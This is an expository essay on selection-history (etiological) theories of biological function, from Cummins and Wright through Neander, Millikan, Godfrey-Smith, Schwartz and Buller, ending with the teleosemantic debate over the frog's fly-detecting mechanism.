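# Functions Fixed by Selection History: Organisms, Learning, Artefacts and Trained Machines

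## What a theory of function has to explain

Biologists and doctors routinely say what the parts of living things are for. The function of the heart is to pump blood, and the function of myelin, the sheath around many nerve fibres, is to help the nerve conduct signals efficiently. A kidney that no longer cleans the blood is malfunctioning. A theory of function is a philosophical account of what makes statements like these true or false.

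Selection-history theories, one family of such accounts, hold that the function of a part is the past effect that explains, through a process of selection, why the part is there. Philosophers usually call these theories etiological, because they trace a function to the causes of a part's existence. On this view, hearts have the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped, which helped the animals that had them leave descendants with hearts of the same kind. Philosophers worked the idea out mainly for the organs and behaviour of animals, and some have since extended it to learned habits, connections in the brain, tools and trained machines.

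### Three demands

The heart is the standard example because it both pumps blood and makes a thumping sound with every beat. The sound is as regular as the pumping, and it can be useful, since a doctor who listens to it may find a fault in time to save the patient. Still, hardly anyone would say that hearts are for thumping. Similarly, noses hold up glasses but are not for that. A theory of function therefore has to distinguish functions from accidental effects, including useful ones.

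A theory should also explain why the part is there. "To pump blood" sounds like a good answer to the question of why animals have hearts, but a heart has to exist before it can pump. Garson's *Function and Teleology* raises the same puzzle about the kidney, whose filtering seems to come too late to explain its presence. A theorist can try to show how an effect could help explain the presence of the thing that produces it, without the future acting on the past, or can argue that function statements never explained presence at all.

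Finally, a theory of function has to explain how a trait can fail to perform its function. A trait is a feature of an organism, such as an organ, a colour or a way of behaving. A type is a kind of thing, and a token is one instance of it. The human heart is a type, and the heart in one patient's chest is a token. In glomerulonephritis, a swelling of the kidney's tiny filters, a token kidney may fail to filter the blood. Doctors say that the kidney is failing at its function, which is still to filter blood, so a theory should allow a token to have a function that it cannot perform. Garson observes that this is easy to understand for a camera, because a broken camera cannot do what its manufacturer made it to do. A kidney has no manufacturer, so it is much less clear what could determine what it is supposed to do.

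*Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996, revised February 2026) describes these three demands as canonical in the debate: a theory of function should distinguish function from accident, explain why the thing with the function is present, and allow for malfunction. Not every philosopher accepts them, and one of the most influential theories of function rejects two.

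### Cummins: function as causal role

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) argues against the assumption that a part's function explains why the part is there. The philosophers of science Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel had treated functional explanation as a deduction from premises about what an animal needs in order to work properly to the conclusion that it has a heart. The deduction is invalid because an artificial pump would also circulate the blood, so the most that follows is that the animal has something that circulates it. Adding that the part is necessary in normal circumstances does not help, because a person with two healthy kidneys does not need the left one, yet it still has a function.

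Cummins thought the mistake was more basic than a faulty deduction. One can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the building has that height. In his view, explaining why vertebrates have hearts by citing pumping makes the same error, because the pumping is causally irrelevant to the heart's being there.

Cummins made an exception for artefacts. The function of a sundial's pointer is to cast a shadow that tells the time, and this explains why the pointer is there, since someone put it there for that purpose. But suppose that a block of stone fell from a ruined building, stuck upright in a mosaic, and has served the local people as a sundial for centuries. Cummins agreed that the stone now has the function of telling the time, but this function does not explain how the stone got there. He argued that hearts and chlorophyll are like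 the fallen stone in this respect, because no agent put them where they are.

Cummins also argued against treating natural selection as a substitute for the agent. The contractile vacuole expels surplus water from single-celled organisms, which keeps them from bursting in fresh water. Some marine species also have the vacuole, although they tend to lose water rather than take in too much. Cummins inferred that what the vacuole does cannot explain its presence, since the explanation is almost certainly the same in both groups. An individual has a vacuole because it inherited a genetic plan that specifies one. Mutation changes such plans regardless of whether the changes are useful. Selection can eliminate bad plans but cannot rewrite them.

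The argument proves less than Cummins wanted. He conceded that a structure's function may help to explain why organisms with that structure still exist, and those who think functions explain a structure's presence can adopt this as the question that functions answer. That question concerns why a type of structure spreads and survives, whereas his argument about mutation concerns how one individual came to have its own instance of it. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, likewise argues that Cummins's dismissal of history rests on a misrepresentation of the role functions play in evolutionary explanation.

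What Cummins put in place of the old view has lasted better than his attack on it. He held that functions explain how a larger system manages to do what it does. A factory line can produce a car because each station can do some simpler job and the jobs come in the right order. The function of a station is whatever job the explanation of the line's output assigns to it. Put generally, the function of a part *x* in a system *s* is to do *F*, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do *G*, if and only if

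- *x* is capable of doing *F* in *s*, and
- the analysis appropriately and adequately explains the capacity of *s* to do *G*, in part by appeal to the capacity of *x* to do *F*.

Let *s* be the circulatory system, *G* the transport of food, oxygen and wastes, and *x* the heart. The heart's function is then pumping rather than thumping, because the thumping does not help explain the transport. A part's causal role is what it contributes in this way to some capacity of the system that contains it. This role does not depend on the part's history or its value for survival. Cummins remarked that if flying stopped helping pigeons survive, a function of their wings would still be to enable them to fly.

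So the analysis separates the heart's pumping from its thumping only once someone has chosen the capacity to explain. Cummins accepted this. He wrote that if a psychologist explained some disposition of the mind by the steady beat a person hears from within, it would not even sound odd to say that the heart functions as a noise-maker. To keep out trivial cases, he added a measure of how worthwhile an analysis is. An analysis is worth more when the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and when the parts are organised in a complex way. An analysis of the body's capacity to produce a throbbing noise rates low because it only identifies parts that make noises. Cummins admitted that this is a matter of degree. The measure also doesn't exclude harmful effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one can analyse how a part contributes to disease or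 death just as one analyses how it contributes to health. Some philosophers see this breadth as a strength, and others think it means the theory no longer fits biological practice.

The definition handles malfunction less well, because it requires that the part be capable of doing *F*. A heart with a hole in its septum, the wall between its two sides, may be unable to circulate enough blood to sustain life. On Cummins's analysis, such a heart lacks that function rather than failing to perform it. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, thinks the framework can do better by saying that a token malfunctions if it cannot play the role that other tokens of its type play in explaining the wider system. This repair is sensible, but it changes the theory by dropping the requirement that whatever has a function can perform it. It also needs a way to count the defective heart as a heart that does not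 depend on what that heart can do.

### Wright's formula

Two years before Cummins, the philosopher Larry Wright had defended the connection between function and presence in an article that, in Godfrey-Smith's judgement, decisively changed the direction of the debate. Wright's definition is very short. To call Z the function of X is to make two claims:

(a) X is there because it does Z,

(b) Z comes about because X is there.

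Godfrey-Smith traces part of the success of Wright's account to a more relaxed idea of explanation. Hempel had wanted to deduce the heart's presence from its function. For Wright, it was enough to cite something that rules out some of the alternatives or makes them less likely, and an effect can sometimes do that. The rest came from his insistence on distinguishing functions from lucky benefits. A benefit, however large, is a function only if the part is there because of it.

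A windscreen wiper fits the formula. It is on the car because it clears water from the glass, and the glass gets clear because the wiper is there. The wiper will also hold a parking ticket in place, but no manufacturer fitted it for that, so clause (a) fails and the ticket-holding is an accident. But a new wiper has never cleared any water. As Cummins pointed out for artefacts in general, it is there at most because of the designer's belief about what it would do. Clause (a) therefore has to mean that someone knew what things of this form can do, and fitted one for that reason.

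The heart raises the same difficulty, but it has no designer to resolve it. A particular heart exists before its first beat, so its own pumping cannot have brought it about. Allen, Bekoff and Lauder, in *Nature's Purposes*, point out that Wright's formula works as a causal claim only if one distinguishes types from tokens, which Wright did not explicitly do. The heart in a patient's chest is there because *earlier* tokens of the same type pumped.

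Natural selection connects the earlier tokens with the later one. It requires that members of a population differ in some trait, that offspring inherit these differences, and that the variants differ in fitness. An organism's fitness is, roughly, how well it is equipped to survive and reproduce in its surroundings. When a variant makes its bearers fitter than their rivals, it tends to become more common over the generations. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz, whom Garson quotes, used the example of cats' claws. Cats with sharp, curved claws caught more mice and did better than cats with other claws, and their kittens inherited the claws. This is why cats now have such claws, and so one can say that the claws are for catching mice.

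This account satisfies both clauses for the heart. Hearts are there because past hearts circulated the blood and so helped their owners to survive and reproduce, and blood circulates because hearts are there. This explanation doesn't require anything in the future to act on the past. The same shift to types also allows for malfunction. On a strict reading, a heart that cannot pump fails clause (b), because no pumping results from its being there. If the clauses describe the type, the defective token still belongs to a line of hearts that exists because its members pumped, and it can inherit their function without their ability. According to Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions*, such tokens sometimes occur because the mechanisms that produce a device work under abnormal conditions, leaving it without the structure it needs to do its job.

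Cummins objected to the formula. If there is a sense of "because" in which the heart is there because it pumps and not because it thumps, he argued, that sense needs analysis as much as "function" does.

### The leaking hose

Christopher Boorse used this weakness to construct counterexamples in *Wright on functions* (1976). In the best known, as Garson retells it, a hose in a laboratory springs a leak and gives off a noxious chemical. Any scientist who comes to seal it breathes the chemical and falls unconscious, so the leak continues. If X is the leak and Z is knocking out scientists, both of Wright's clauses are satisfied. The leak is still there because it knocks out scientists (a), and the scientists pass out as a result of the leak's being there (b). By Wright's formula, the function of the leak is therefore to knock out scientists.

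One could accept that result, but it implies something even harder to believe. If the leak has this function, then a leak whose fumes were too weak to overcome anyone would be defective, just as a heart too weak to pump is defective.

Other examples raise the same problem as the hose. Boorse also described obesity that leads to a sedentary life, which in turn keeps the person obese. Godfrey-Smith adapts the point to a small rock that holds up a larger one in a fast stream and would wash away without the weight on top of it. Wright's formula can even give a heart the function of making a noise. If a doctor hears something wrong and saves the patient, the heart is still beating partly because it thumped. In each case an effect helps to keep its own cause in place, which is all the formula requires for that effect to be a function.

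Sharp claws prevailed in cats because the other claws in the population were worse at catching mice. The leak never had a rival. As Garson points out, it is not there because it was better than something else at knocking out scientists. Nor did obesity win out over some other trait by making people sedentary. Mitchell's dissertation *"Why" Functions* (1987) states the general condition that a consequence can explain why an item is present if the item was selected, from a variety of options, for having that consequence. On this reading, the "because" in clause (a) covers only histories in which some variants replaced others because of their effects, rather than any causal history in which an effect feeds back on its source. This excludes the leak, the rock and the life-saving thump, but still includes the claws.

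Boorse considered adding a selection requirement but rejected it. Many others adopted it, including Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan, who specified more exactly what an effect must have done to count as selected. Garson thinks some theory of this type is probably the most widely held among philosophers. But several defenders of such theories, including Godfrey-Smith, also keep Cummins's notion for the sciences that study how a system works.

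The repair makes the theory less general. Millikan's version requires that the item be selected and also that it belong to a lineage of copies, which rules out the leak because the leak has no ancestors. Godfrey-Smith accepts this restriction for biology but notes that it makes learning harder to account for. Fred Dretske had argued that an animal, while learning, can recruit an inner state to control a movement because the state indicates some condition in the world, and that indicating this condition thereby becomes the state's function. Wright's formula covers this case easily. Millikan's version has trouble with it because the state arises within one animal's lifetime, and it is hard to find earlier copies that the animal recruited for the same reason.

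## Functions as effects that were selected for

Selection-history theorists usually call the effect that fixes a trait's function a "selected effect". By the early 1990s the main theories of this kind rested on two definitions of function. Both definitions give hearts and claws the same functions, but they cover different ranges of things and serve different purposes.

### Two definitions

According to Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, the proper function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Her full definition, which Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, quotes, concerns an item X, such as a heart, that belongs to an organism O. It is a proper function of X to do F if

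- items of X's type did F in O's ancestors,
- doing F contributed to the inclusive fitness of those ancestors, and
- doing F caused natural selection to favour the genotype that X expresses.

An organism's inclusive fitness includes the help it gives its relatives, who share many of its genes, to reproduce. A genotype is the set of gene variants an organism carries.

The clause about fitness matters because some genes spread at their bearer's expense. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, a gene called the segregation distorter disables sperm that carry its rival. A male with one copy therefore has the gene in 95 to 99 per cent of his working sperm, while males with two copies are sterile or die young. Disabling rival sperm explains why the gene survives, so a definition based only on what selection had favoured would make this effect the gene's function. Buller notes that biologists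 do not describe such subversive effects as functions. Neander's clause excludes the case because the effect does not make flies fitter. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, prefers to count the effect as a function relative to the gene rather than to the fly.

Millikan's definition mentions neither organisms nor genes. In the outline that Griffiths quotes, an item A has the direct proper function F if

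- A is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy,
- those earlier items did F, partly because of the properties that A has copied from them, and
- A exists because they did F.

In Millikan's sense, one thing is a copy of another if they share some feature and the copy would have differed in that feature had the original differed. A chain of copies forms a lineage. Parents pass on genes rather than hearts, so Millikan also counts items as a lineage if copied genes have the function of producing them. The formal version, in her book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), also compares the ancestors with other things that lacked the copied character. Across the whole group, having the character must have been positively correlated with doing F, and this correlation must help to explain why A exists. The things that lacked the character are the rivals that were missing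 from the case of the leaking hose.

Under Millikan's definition, a word, a gesture or the shape of a tool can have a direct proper function if people kept copying it because of what it did. Neander's definition applies only to what genotypes produce. Millikan needed the wider range because she wanted a notion of function that would support a theory of meaning. She uses a separate notion, the derived proper function, for new items that have no suitable ancestors.

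Millikan and Neander also disagreed about what kind of definition they were giving. William Harvey described the heart's function in 1616 without knowing about natural selection, so he could hardly have meant "selected effect" by "function". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan replied that she was not analysing what anyone means by the word. She was giving a theoretical definition, like the definition of water as H₂O, and Harvey could know that hearts are for pumping without knowing what makes this true. Neander defended conceptual analysis but restricted it to the concept that present-day biologists use. Both replies answer the objection about Harvey, but Neander's means that her theory has to fit how biologists use the word, and much of the later argument over vestigial organs is about that usage.

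### Selection of and selection for

Both definitions have to pick out one effect from several that always occur together. The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the standard way of doing this in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using the example of a child's toy. The toy is a closed cylinder divided by discs, each with smaller holes than the disc above. The balls inside come in several sizes, and balls of the same size have the same colour. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which are green, reach the bottom. There was selection *of* green balls, because they reached the bottom, but selection *for* smallness, because their size, not their colour, let them through the holes.

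The same distinction applies to populations. Suppose that 10 per cent of a population of bears have a thick coat, that cubs inherit their parents' type of coat, and that bears with thick coats leave 1.1 offspring on average for every 1.0 left by the others. Let *p* be the share of bears with the thick coat and *w* their relative fitness. Their share in the next generation is then

p' = p·w / (mean w)

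where the mean is taken over the whole population. At the start it is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.01, so *p'* is 0.11/1.01, or about 10.9 per cent. Each generation multiplies the ratio of thick coats to thin ones by 1.1. To get from 10 to 90 per cent, the ratio has to rise from 1:9 to 9:1, which is a factor of 81. This takes ln 81 / ln 1.1, or about 46 generations. The model ignores chance and assumes that the advantage stays the same throughout.

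The coat's function depends on why bears with thick coats had a fitness of 1.1 rather than 1.0, and the calculation doesn't include the reason. Buller makes this point with polar bears, whose thick coats are both warm and heavy. Because the same bears have both properties, warmth and weight each have a fitness of 1.1 and spread from 10 to 90 per cent over the same 46 generations. If bears with thick coats left more cubs because they lost less heat, there was selection *for* warmth and only selection *of* weight, and the coat's function is to keep the bear warm. If the weight had helped them win fights, and warmth had made no difference, the coat would have a different function with the same numbers.

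To find that cause, we have to work out how the coat contributed to the ancestors' capacity to survive and reproduce, which is a causal-role analysis of the kind Cummins described. Griffiths and Buller both conclude that selection-history theories depend on Cummins's method rather than competing with it. Cummins's own theory can count almost any effect as a function because it leaves open which system and which capacity to analyse. Selection-history theories remove that choice by specifying that the systems are the ancestors and the capacity is their fitness.

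### Why old selection does not count

Neither definition specifies when the selection must have happened, although Griffiths reports that Neander meant the recent evolutionary past. The timing matters for traits that are no longer useful. Kraemer (2014), in *Revisiting recent etiological theories of functions*, gives the example of the human appendix, which is thought to have helped some remote ancestors digest cellulose, the tough material in plant cell walls. If selection at any time is enough to give a trait a function, digesting cellulose is still the appendix's function, and every human appendix is malfunctioning. But biologists call the appendix vestigial, meaning that it has lost its former function.

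Other traits have changed their function. Feathers may have spread because they kept animals warm and only later helped them to fly. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate. Some eels stun prey with electric organs that may once have served only to detect it. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, takes these examples from Godfrey-Smith, who used them to argue that early selection is hard to discover and likely to give the wrong function.

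Godfrey-Smith's modern history theory (1994) uses a definition much like Millikan's but requires the selection to be recent. For an item to have the function F, it must belong to a family of copies that are parts of a larger biological system, such as an organism. Members of the family must exist now partly because, in the recent past, selection favoured earlier members for contributing to the fitness of such systems by doing F. Godfrey-Smith set no fixed period, and held that episodes of selection matter less the further back they lie. The theory also fits a distinction that researchers in animal behaviour make between asking what a behaviour is for and asking how it evolved. On Godfrey-Smith's view, functional explanations are the subset of evolutionary explanations that cite recent selection.

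Griffiths tried to specify how recent the selection must be. A useless organ tends to shrink over the generations because building it uses resources, as the eyes of cave animals have done, but it can shrink only if mutations produce smaller versions. He defined an evolutionarily significant period for a trait as one long enough, given the mutation rate and population size, for enough variants to arise that the trait would degenerate if it contributed nothing. On his account, an effect F is a function of the trait if selection during the last such period explains why some members of the population still have the trait, and if that explanation must include F. He also counted selection that would have acted in that period if mutations had not been unusually rare.

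The definition requires an explanation of why the trait is still present, which may differ from the explanation of why it spread. Griffiths read Neander as requiring that the trait's genotype increase its share of the gene pool, and he gave a counterexample from game theory. "Doves" settle disputes by posturing and run away if attacked, while "Hawks" fight in earnest. When a few Hawks arrive in a population of Doves, they prosper because nearly every opponent retreats. As Hawks become common, they meet and injure one another, until the two types do equally well. The share of Doves falls throughout, but Doves remain because retreating saved their ancestors from injury, so avoiding injury is a function of retreating. The objection has less force against the wording of Neander's definition that Buller and Schwartz quote, which requires only that selection favoured the genotype.

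Joshua Christie and colleagues (2022) have since raised a broader version of the worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that cases where a trait's value depends on how common it is, or where traits and environments change each other, are so widespread that the simple histories philosophers use are of little interest. Samir Okasha replied that the problem is smaller if populations usually settle into a stable balance. The Hawks and Doves do settle into one, and once they have, it is clear enough why there are still Doves.

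### Traits with no rivals left

Requiring selection to be recent creates a difficulty. Suppose that every bear comes to have the thick coat. The mean fitness then equals *w*, so by the equation *p* does not change. The coat keeps every bear as warm as before, but there is no longer any variation for selection to act on. If this goes on for long enough, there will have been no recent selection for warmth, and the theory will imply that the coat has no function.

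Schwartz argues that this may be common. Selection can reduce variation in important traits by favouring genetic arrangements that shield them from mutation. In one experiment he cites, Stearns and Kawecki introduced random genetic changes into fruit flies and found that the traits that mattered most to fitness varied least. Even where a trait does vary, selection may preserve it for an effect other than its supposed function. A mutation that makes feathers worse for flying may also make chicks die of cold before they can fly. Researchers who disabled the *Syk* gene in mice to study its role in the immune system found that most of the mice died around birth, apparently because blood vessels also need the gene to develop. Selection may therefore preserve *Syk* for its role in blood vessel development rather than its role in immunity.

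Schwartz objects, in part, that biologists are sure hearts are for pumping but seldom have the data to show that selection has recently favoured hearts for pumping. Godfrey-Smith had accepted that if functions explain why traits are there, some function statements may turn out to be false. Missing data do not refute a theory, but Godfrey-Smith had set out to describe the concept that biologists use, and it would be odd if biologists using that concept had to be unsure about the heart.

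Under Schwartz's alternative, the continuing usefulness account, a trait has the function F if selection favoured it for doing F at some time, perhaps long ago, and it has recently helped organisms that have it survive and reproduce by doing F. The appendix lacks the function of digesting cellulose because it has not recently helped anyone survive and reproduce by digesting cellulose. The thick coat that all bears now have keeps its function because selection once favoured it and it still keeps them warm.

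Neander objected in 2006 that a complete absence of variation over an evolutionarily significant time almost never occurs, because mutations continue after a trait has become universal. Kraemer answers with a calculation. Some people find the compound phenylthiocarbamide (PTC) bitter, while others can hardly taste it, and a single gene accounts for most of the difference. PTC resembles substances in cabbage and broccoli that can damage the thyroid of people who get little iodine. Kraemer imagines an isolated population of 1,000 people in a region poor in iodine, where selection has made the taster variant universal. To find how often a harmful mutation would arise in this gene, he multiplies

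- 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per position, per person and generation,
- 1,002 positions in the gene,
- 2/3, the share of mutations that change the protein,
- 0.72, the share of those that he assumes to be harmful, and
- 1,000 people.

The result is roughly 0.01 per generation, or one harmful mutation about every 2,400 years. With a lower estimate of the mutation rate, the interval is about 19,000 years. Chance may then remove the mutation before selection can act on it. Throughout that time, tasting protects everyone and there is no selection for it.

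This invented case depends on the population being small. With a million people, the same calculation gives about ten harmful mutations in every generation. Neander's reply therefore works for large populations, and even better for complex traits that depend on many genes, but it fails for a simple trait in a small, isolated group, which a definition also has to cover.

Godfrey-Smith can save the tasters' function by counting several thousand years as recent. But then a trait that became useless two thousand years ago still has its old function, which the time limit was meant to prevent. Griffiths's period lengthens automatically where mutations are rare, so the tasters keep their function, but if iodine became plentiful, they would also keep it for thousands of years after tasting had stopped protecting them. Griffiths accepts something close to this when he allows the same trait to be a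 vestige in one population and not in another. Schwartz's account gives the more natural answer in both situations, since the function lasts while tasting protects people and lapses fairly soon after the protection ends. However, "recently" remains as vague as it was for Godfrey-Smith.

Schwartz still requires some selection at some time, but some useful traits may never have had a rival. Buller describes a trait that helps to make eggs or sperm and for which no alternative ever arose by mutation. Alternatives might also have arisen only in groups that lived in different conditions. The groups' unequal success would then show nothing about the traits, because the conditions differed too. Or a complex organ might have beaten its rivals although one of its parts was the same in all of them. On Schwartz's account, the organ then has a function but the part does not, even though the organ cannot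 work without it.

Buller's remedy is to drop the requirement of selection. Under his "weak" theory, a trait has the function F if it is hereditary, past instances contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors by doing F, and this helped to reproduce the trait in that lineage. The "strong" theory adds that selection favoured the trait over alternatives because it did F. The weak theory still allows for malfunction. A diseased kidney has the function of filtering blood because it descends from kidneys that kept their owners alive by doing so. Buller holds that a trait is hereditary only if genes could make it vary, so the weak theory requires possible variation but not actual variation. No gene could make a fish weightless, so the theory does not give a flying fish's weight the function of bringing the fish back to the water.

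The weak theory needs a time limit as well, since appendices once contributed to fitness. It also has a difficulty that Buller does not discuss. The life-saving thump becomes a problem again if the patient later had children, because the thumping then contributed to her fitness and helped to reproduce hearts in her lineage. The weak theory therefore seems to give her children's hearts the function of thumping. The strong theory does not, because thumping hearts never displaced silent ones. One could require that an effect contribute regularly and not just in a lucky case, but the definition contains no such threshold. Schwartz avoids the problem by keeping past selection, but his theory denies functions to useful traits that never varied. Those traits are probably rarer than traits that have merely stopped varying, so his compromise has the smaller drawback.

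### What selection explains

Buller has another reason for thinking that selection is dispensable. Like Sober, he accepts Cummins's point that selection changes how common a trait is but does not explain why any individual has it. He concludes that requiring selection adds nothing to the explanation of why a trait is there.

Neander argued in 1995 that selection does more than this, because complex traits arise in steps. Buller retells her argument with an imaginary asexual species. Its members began with the gene sequence *abc* and now have *ABC*, which produces a useful trait. Before the last mutation, selection had made *ABc* universal, so a single change, from *c* to *C*, was enough to produce *ABC*. If *Abc* had been universal instead, two changes would have had to occur at once. If each change has a one in a million chance per birth, the chance of both together is one in a trillion.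 By making *ABc* common, selection made *ABC* far more likely to appear. Neander concluded that selection is one of the causes of the trait's presence in each later organism that has it.

Buller replies that selection made *ABC* more likely to appear somewhere in the population, but not more likely to appear in one organism rather than another. The first organism with *ABC* had it because its parent had *ABc* and one gene mutated. This is convincing if one holds the organism's parentage fixed. But without selection, the parent might well have carried *Abc*, or some other animal might have been born in its place. Whether selection helps to explain an individual's traits therefore depends on whether it makes sense to ask how that same individual would have turned out with a different ancestry, which biology does not settle.

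Defenders of selected effects don't need to settle this dispute. Griffiths's definition concerns why a trait is still present in a population, and everyone in the dispute agrees that selection is relevant to that. Buller finds it paradoxical to define the function of an individual heart and then use that function to explain why a species has hearts. But the definition assigns the function to the individual heart because the heart belongs to a lineage, and selection helps explain why that lineage persists.

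Some philosophers, including Denis Walsh and André Ariew, doubt that selection is a cause even in populations. On their statistical reading, a trait's fitness is only an average over the lives of the organisms that have it. Individual events, such as one bear freezing and another finding a mate, had causes. The figure of 1.1 summarises these events, and the rise from 10 to 90 per cent follows by arithmetic, without an additional force called selection. Rama (2023), in *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics*, argues that this would undermine selection-history theories. If "selection for" names a cause that acts on populations, and there is no such cause, a function statement no longer causally explains why the trait exists. Rama adds that functions would then supply only statistical norms, whereas Neander and Millikan both insist that what an item is supposed to do differs from what is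 usual. For example, sperm are for fertilising eggs, though very few do so.

Rama recognises that a trait's fitness is not a measure of what is typical, and rests the objection on the claim that a norm of function needs a causal basis. But the statistical reading leaves such a basis in place, because it locates the causes of evolution in the lives of individual organisms. Causes of this kind fixed the coat's function. Warmth kept particular bears alive, and they had cubs with coats like their own. The weak theory needs no other causes. The strong theory can treat "selection for warmth" as a summary of these events and of how bears with thin coats fared worse. Its defenders would have to give up the claim that selection is a further cause of the coat's success, beyond what happened to the bears.

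## What standard a function sets and what counts as failing it

A selected effect also sets a standard of success, which a heart that cannot pump fails to meet. Applying the standard requires stating the effect exactly, which is harder than the examples so far suggest. A bear's coat is both warm and heavy, and we can ask which property helped. But some effects of a trait help by causing further effects, and then all of them helped, so asking which one helped does not single out one effect.

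The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* retells Neander's example of an antelope gene that changed the shape of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The new shape increased the antelopes' oxygen uptake, which allowed them to move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture in summer. Better food made them more resistant to disease, quicker to escape predators and more attractive to mates, so they left more offspring. Unlike the heart's thumping, which is a by-product, all of these effects were selected for.

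Suppose a farmer fences one of these antelopes into a valley. Its blood takes up oxygen as well as ever, but it never reaches the high pasture. The blood is plainly the wrong place for a vet to look for the fault. But if the function of the haemoglobin includes getting the animal to pasture, then the haemoglobin is failing and the vet should look there. A theory of function therefore needs a way to decide how much of the chain of effects belongs to the standard for a particular part.

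### The frog's tongue

Most of the argument about what standard a function sets has concerned the example of a frog. The frog feeds by darting out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving that passes its eyes. When such a thing appears, the frog's nervous system enters a state, which philosophers call R, that triggers the strike. Philosophers disagree about whether the mechanism that produces R is for detecting small dark moving things, flies, or food.

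Philosophers care about the answer because of teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain what a state represents by the functions of the state or of the systems that make and use it. These theories are meant to explain how a brain state can be wrong. Suppose someone mistakes crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat. If a state represented whatever caused it, this person's state would represent cats or crumpled paper, and there would be no mistake. If the state instead has the function of occurring when a cat is there, its occurring in response to paper is an error. But this explanation works only if the function is definite, because each description of the frog's mechanism gives a different list of errors.

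| What happens | If R is for small dark moving things | If R is for flies | If R is for food |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy frog strikes at a fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A healthy frog strikes at a small edible beetle | correct | error | correct |
| A healthy frog strikes at a passing airgun pellet | correct | error | error |
| A brain-damaged frog strikes at a human hand | error | error | error |

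Jerry Fodor, who had devised and quickly repudiated a theory of this kind, argued that the function is indeterminate. Assume for simplicity that the small dark moving things in the frog's natural habitat were exactly the flies. Snapping at flies was then just as useful as snapping at small dark moving things. We can call the mechanism a fly detector or a detector of small dark moving things, and the history of selection gives us no reason to prefer either name. If what R represents depends on which name we choose, the theory has not explained representation in purely natural terms.

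The usual reply appeals to Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, but as Neander and others have pointed out, this doesn't settle the case of the frog. The look of the flies made ancestral frogs strike, and the nutrients in the flies kept the frogs alive. The frogs would have starved if either had been missing. Dropping Fodor's assumption doesn't help either. Even if many small dark moving things in the pond had been inedible, both properties would still have contributed to the frog's success. The frog's mechanism presents the same problem as the antelope's haemoglobin.

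Fodor also pressed the objection with properties that always occur together. Every triangle has both three sides and three angles, and he assumed that every animal with a heart also has a kidney. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers by asking whether the two properties have different causal powers. Having a heart and having a kidney do, so a mechanism could respond to one and not the other, and selection could favour it for that response. If the causal powers are the same, it is reasonable to say that there is only one property, described in two ways. Something other than selection then has to explain why thinking of a figure as three-sided differs from thinking of it as three-angled.

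#### Neander's answer

Neander's 1995 rule for chains of effects, quoted in Winning's *Internal perspectivalism* (2020), gives priority, among the true descriptions of a trait's function, to the one at the lowest, most mechanistic level. The effect named after "by" is at the lower level. The antelopes reached high ground by taking up more oxygen, not the other way round. So the haemoglobin's standard is oxygen uptake, and the antelope in the valley has nothing wrong with its blood. Similarly, the frog catches food by detecting small dark moving things.

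Taken by itself, this rule goes too far. The frog detects small dark moving things by responding to patterns of light on its retina, so the patterns of light would be lower still. Neander's later theory, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, avoids this with two requirements:

- R represents a feature only if selection favoured the visual system for producing R in response to that feature.
- If the system responded to one thing as a means of responding to another, R represents the thing at the end and not the means.

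The first requirement excludes food. A frog's visual system is not sensitive to nutritional value, since a pellet that looks like a fly affects it just as a fly does. Selection could not have favoured earlier visual systems for a sensitivity that none of them had. The second requirement excludes the light, because those systems responded to the light as a means of responding to the object. That leaves something small, dark and moving.

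So a healthy frog that swallows a pellet has made no perceptual error. Error is still possible, although some early contributors to the debate thought this would rule it out. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Its visual system then produces R in response to things that are neither small nor dark.

#### Millikan's answer

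Millikan starts with how a signal is used. In her theory, a representation always stands between a system that produces it and a system that uses it, which she calls the consumer. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. It has this meaning even though beavers may often splash when there is no danger, because splashes coincided with danger often enough for diving to be beneficial overall.

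In the frog, the visual system is the producer of the signal R, and the mechanism that moves the tongue is its consumer. The tongue mechanism's function is to feed the frog. It has done this in the past only when R coincided with food, so on Millikan's theory R means that there is food here now. When a frog strikes at a pellet, R is wrong even if every part of the frog is working.

The same reasoning applies to a case that had troubled Dretske. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down along the earth's magnetic field to mud with little oxygen, where they can live. A person with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. Dretske could not say whether this was an error, because the magnets' function might be to indicate the direction of either magnetic north or the mud. Millikan answers that the mechanisms that use the magnets need them to point towards less oxygen.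 Pointing to magnetic north helps these mechanisms only as long as it leads there.

The revised entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics have asked why R does not mean "food that is not infected, with no crow standing by", since an infected fly or a nearby crow could also have spoiled the benefit to the frog. Millikan replies that R could mean this only if the visual system had the function of matching R to such circumstances, and that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about them. But this reply seems to exclude food too, since nothing reaching the eye distinguishes nutritious objects from pellets. The look of a fly was a guide to food only because most things that looked like that were food, and presumably most of them were uninfected food, so if that sort of correlation is enough, the reply does not exclude infection. Requiring the eye to be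 sensitive to the difference would exclude infection, but it would also exclude food, and Millikan's answer would become the same as Neander's.

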